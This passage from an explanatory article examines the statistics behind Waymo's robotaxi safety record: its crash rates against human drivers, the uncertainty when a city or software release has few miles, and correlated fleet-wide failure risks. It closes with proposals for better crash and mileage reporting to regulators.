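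Teoh and colleagues caution that their judgements about which crashes people would report are subjective and that the mileage comes from Waymo. Nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to injure, which may explain part of the drop in injuries but not the drop in crashes overall. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with airbag deployment, and its cars' airbags work whether or not anyone is inside.

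The comparison group is a bigger problem for using these results as proof under the UN rules. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, while the rules call for a comparison with a competent and careful one. Waymo says that nobody has good data on how many miles unimpaired, attentive drivers cover, so their crash rate is hard to establish. Suppose careful drivers had only 40% as many crashes per mile as the average. Waymo's 68% advantage in the IIHS study would shrink to 20%, and the confidence interval would just reach zero. If the same 40% applied to serious crashes, Waymo's advantage there would still be about 87%, so those crashes would be the main evidence in its favor.

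Crash rates are much less certain for specific types of crashes than for all crashes combined. The IIHS study included only three crashes with cyclists, so the rate could have been anywhere from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times as high. Waymo, with more than five times the mileage, reports nine crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65. More driving can therefore settle some questions that a smaller study leaves open.

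### New cities and new software

The average is least informative about a place where the cars have only just arrived. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this figure was based on two crashes in little more than half a million miles. The true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had. The early worry about Austin looks unfounded, but residents had to share the road with the cars before anyone could know that.

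Results from one city partly carry over to others. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is large in all five areas in its data, ranging from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. An operator entering another mild, sunny city can reasonably expect a similar improvement. But none of the five areas gets much snow, so the data provide almost no evidence about driving in it.

Comparisons between cities also go wrong easily. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) lists 74 Waymo crashes of any severity in Austin over the eleven months to April 2026 and estimates that Waymo drove 7.3 million miles there in that time. That gives about 10 crashes per million miles, compared with about 3 in Phoenix. But the study allocated total mileage by each city's share since the service began, which underestimates mileage in a city where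 the service is growing fast. Combined with Waymo's later totals, its figures imply about 10 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026 alone. Much of Austin's higher crash rate may therefore come from underestimated mileage.

Updates raise a similar problem, because a new release may behave differently from the software that produced the record. Waymo pools nearly all its releases in these statistics, arguing that splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. The insurance study's period spans three software versions, averaging about 39 million miles each. If a version covered that distance without a serious injury, its operator could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.08 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.21. If it covered the same distance without a death, the 95% upper bound would be 7.7 deaths per 100 million miles, seven times the national human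 rate. A single version can therefore provide useful evidence about serious injuries before it is replaced, but hardly any about deaths.

Operators can reply that consecutive releases share most of their code, so miles driven on earlier releases are still some evidence about the new one, though how much is a matter of judgement. Waymo also tests each release against its own acceptance criteria before deploying it. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases suit systems whose design stays fixed until the next certification, and that AI systems may change much more often. Their point is about AI in general, but it applies to a driving model that engineers retrain every few months.

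### Disasters that strike a whole fleet

The 3/n calculation assumes that the risk of a death on each mile is independent of the risk on other miles. That assumption can fail when every car in a fleet runs the same software, as the San Francisco power cut showed on a small scale.

Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year, close to Waymo's recent pace, and has a hidden fault that appears only in a major earthquake and would then kill 100 people. If such an earthquake happens about once in 20 years, the fault causes an average of five deaths a year, or 2.5 per 100 million miles, more than twice the rate for human drivers. Yet the fleet has a 78% chance of driving for five years without such an earthquake. If nobody died in other crashes, it would then have driven a billion miles without a death, and the usual formula would give an upper bound of 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles.

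A larger fleet does not provide evidence about earthquakes any sooner. Doubling the number of cars doubles the distance driven each year, but earthquakes remain just as rare, and a fault in the decision model that one exposes could kill twice as many people. For disasters like this, the evidence has to come from analysis, simulations and drills.

### Records that would settle more of the dispute

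Better public records could narrow the disagreement about ordinary crashes fairly quickly. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents before they could read them, and they consider this method unsustainable as fleets grow. They want every company to report its mileage by month and location and state whether a person was supervising. They also want one marked main record for each crash, standard codes for damage and injuries, and a distinction between remote driving and remote advice.

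Companies would also have to report the software release for each crash and mile so that regulators could check whether past results predict future ones. Before entering a city or installing a major update, a company could publish a predicted range for its injury-crash rate. Five million miles would often be enough for a rough check. At Waymo's present rate, its cars would have about 3 injury crashes in that distance, while human drivers would have about 19. Regulators would have a reason to trust the next prediction if results fell within the published ranges in city after city. If the predictions failed mainly after updates or in unfamiliar climates, regulators would know to give earlier miles less weight in those conditions.

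Testing the heavy-tail argument requires a different record, a log of exceptions with the date, the mileage, the harm done and whether the type was new. Someone outside the company should define the types in advance, so that merging categories cannot make the tail look shorter. Koopman's objection would be weaker if new types became rarer and less harmful as repairs accumulated, and stronger if the share of exceptions that were new types stayed level through thousands of repairs.

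Even perfect logs would not reveal the fault that an earthquake triggers until an earthquake happened. Operators can reduce the possible damage by installing a new release on a small part of the fleet first and by rehearsing regional failures with emergency services. But a staged release would not have helped in the San Francisco power cut, because the cars had been requesting confirmation since the early days of the service.
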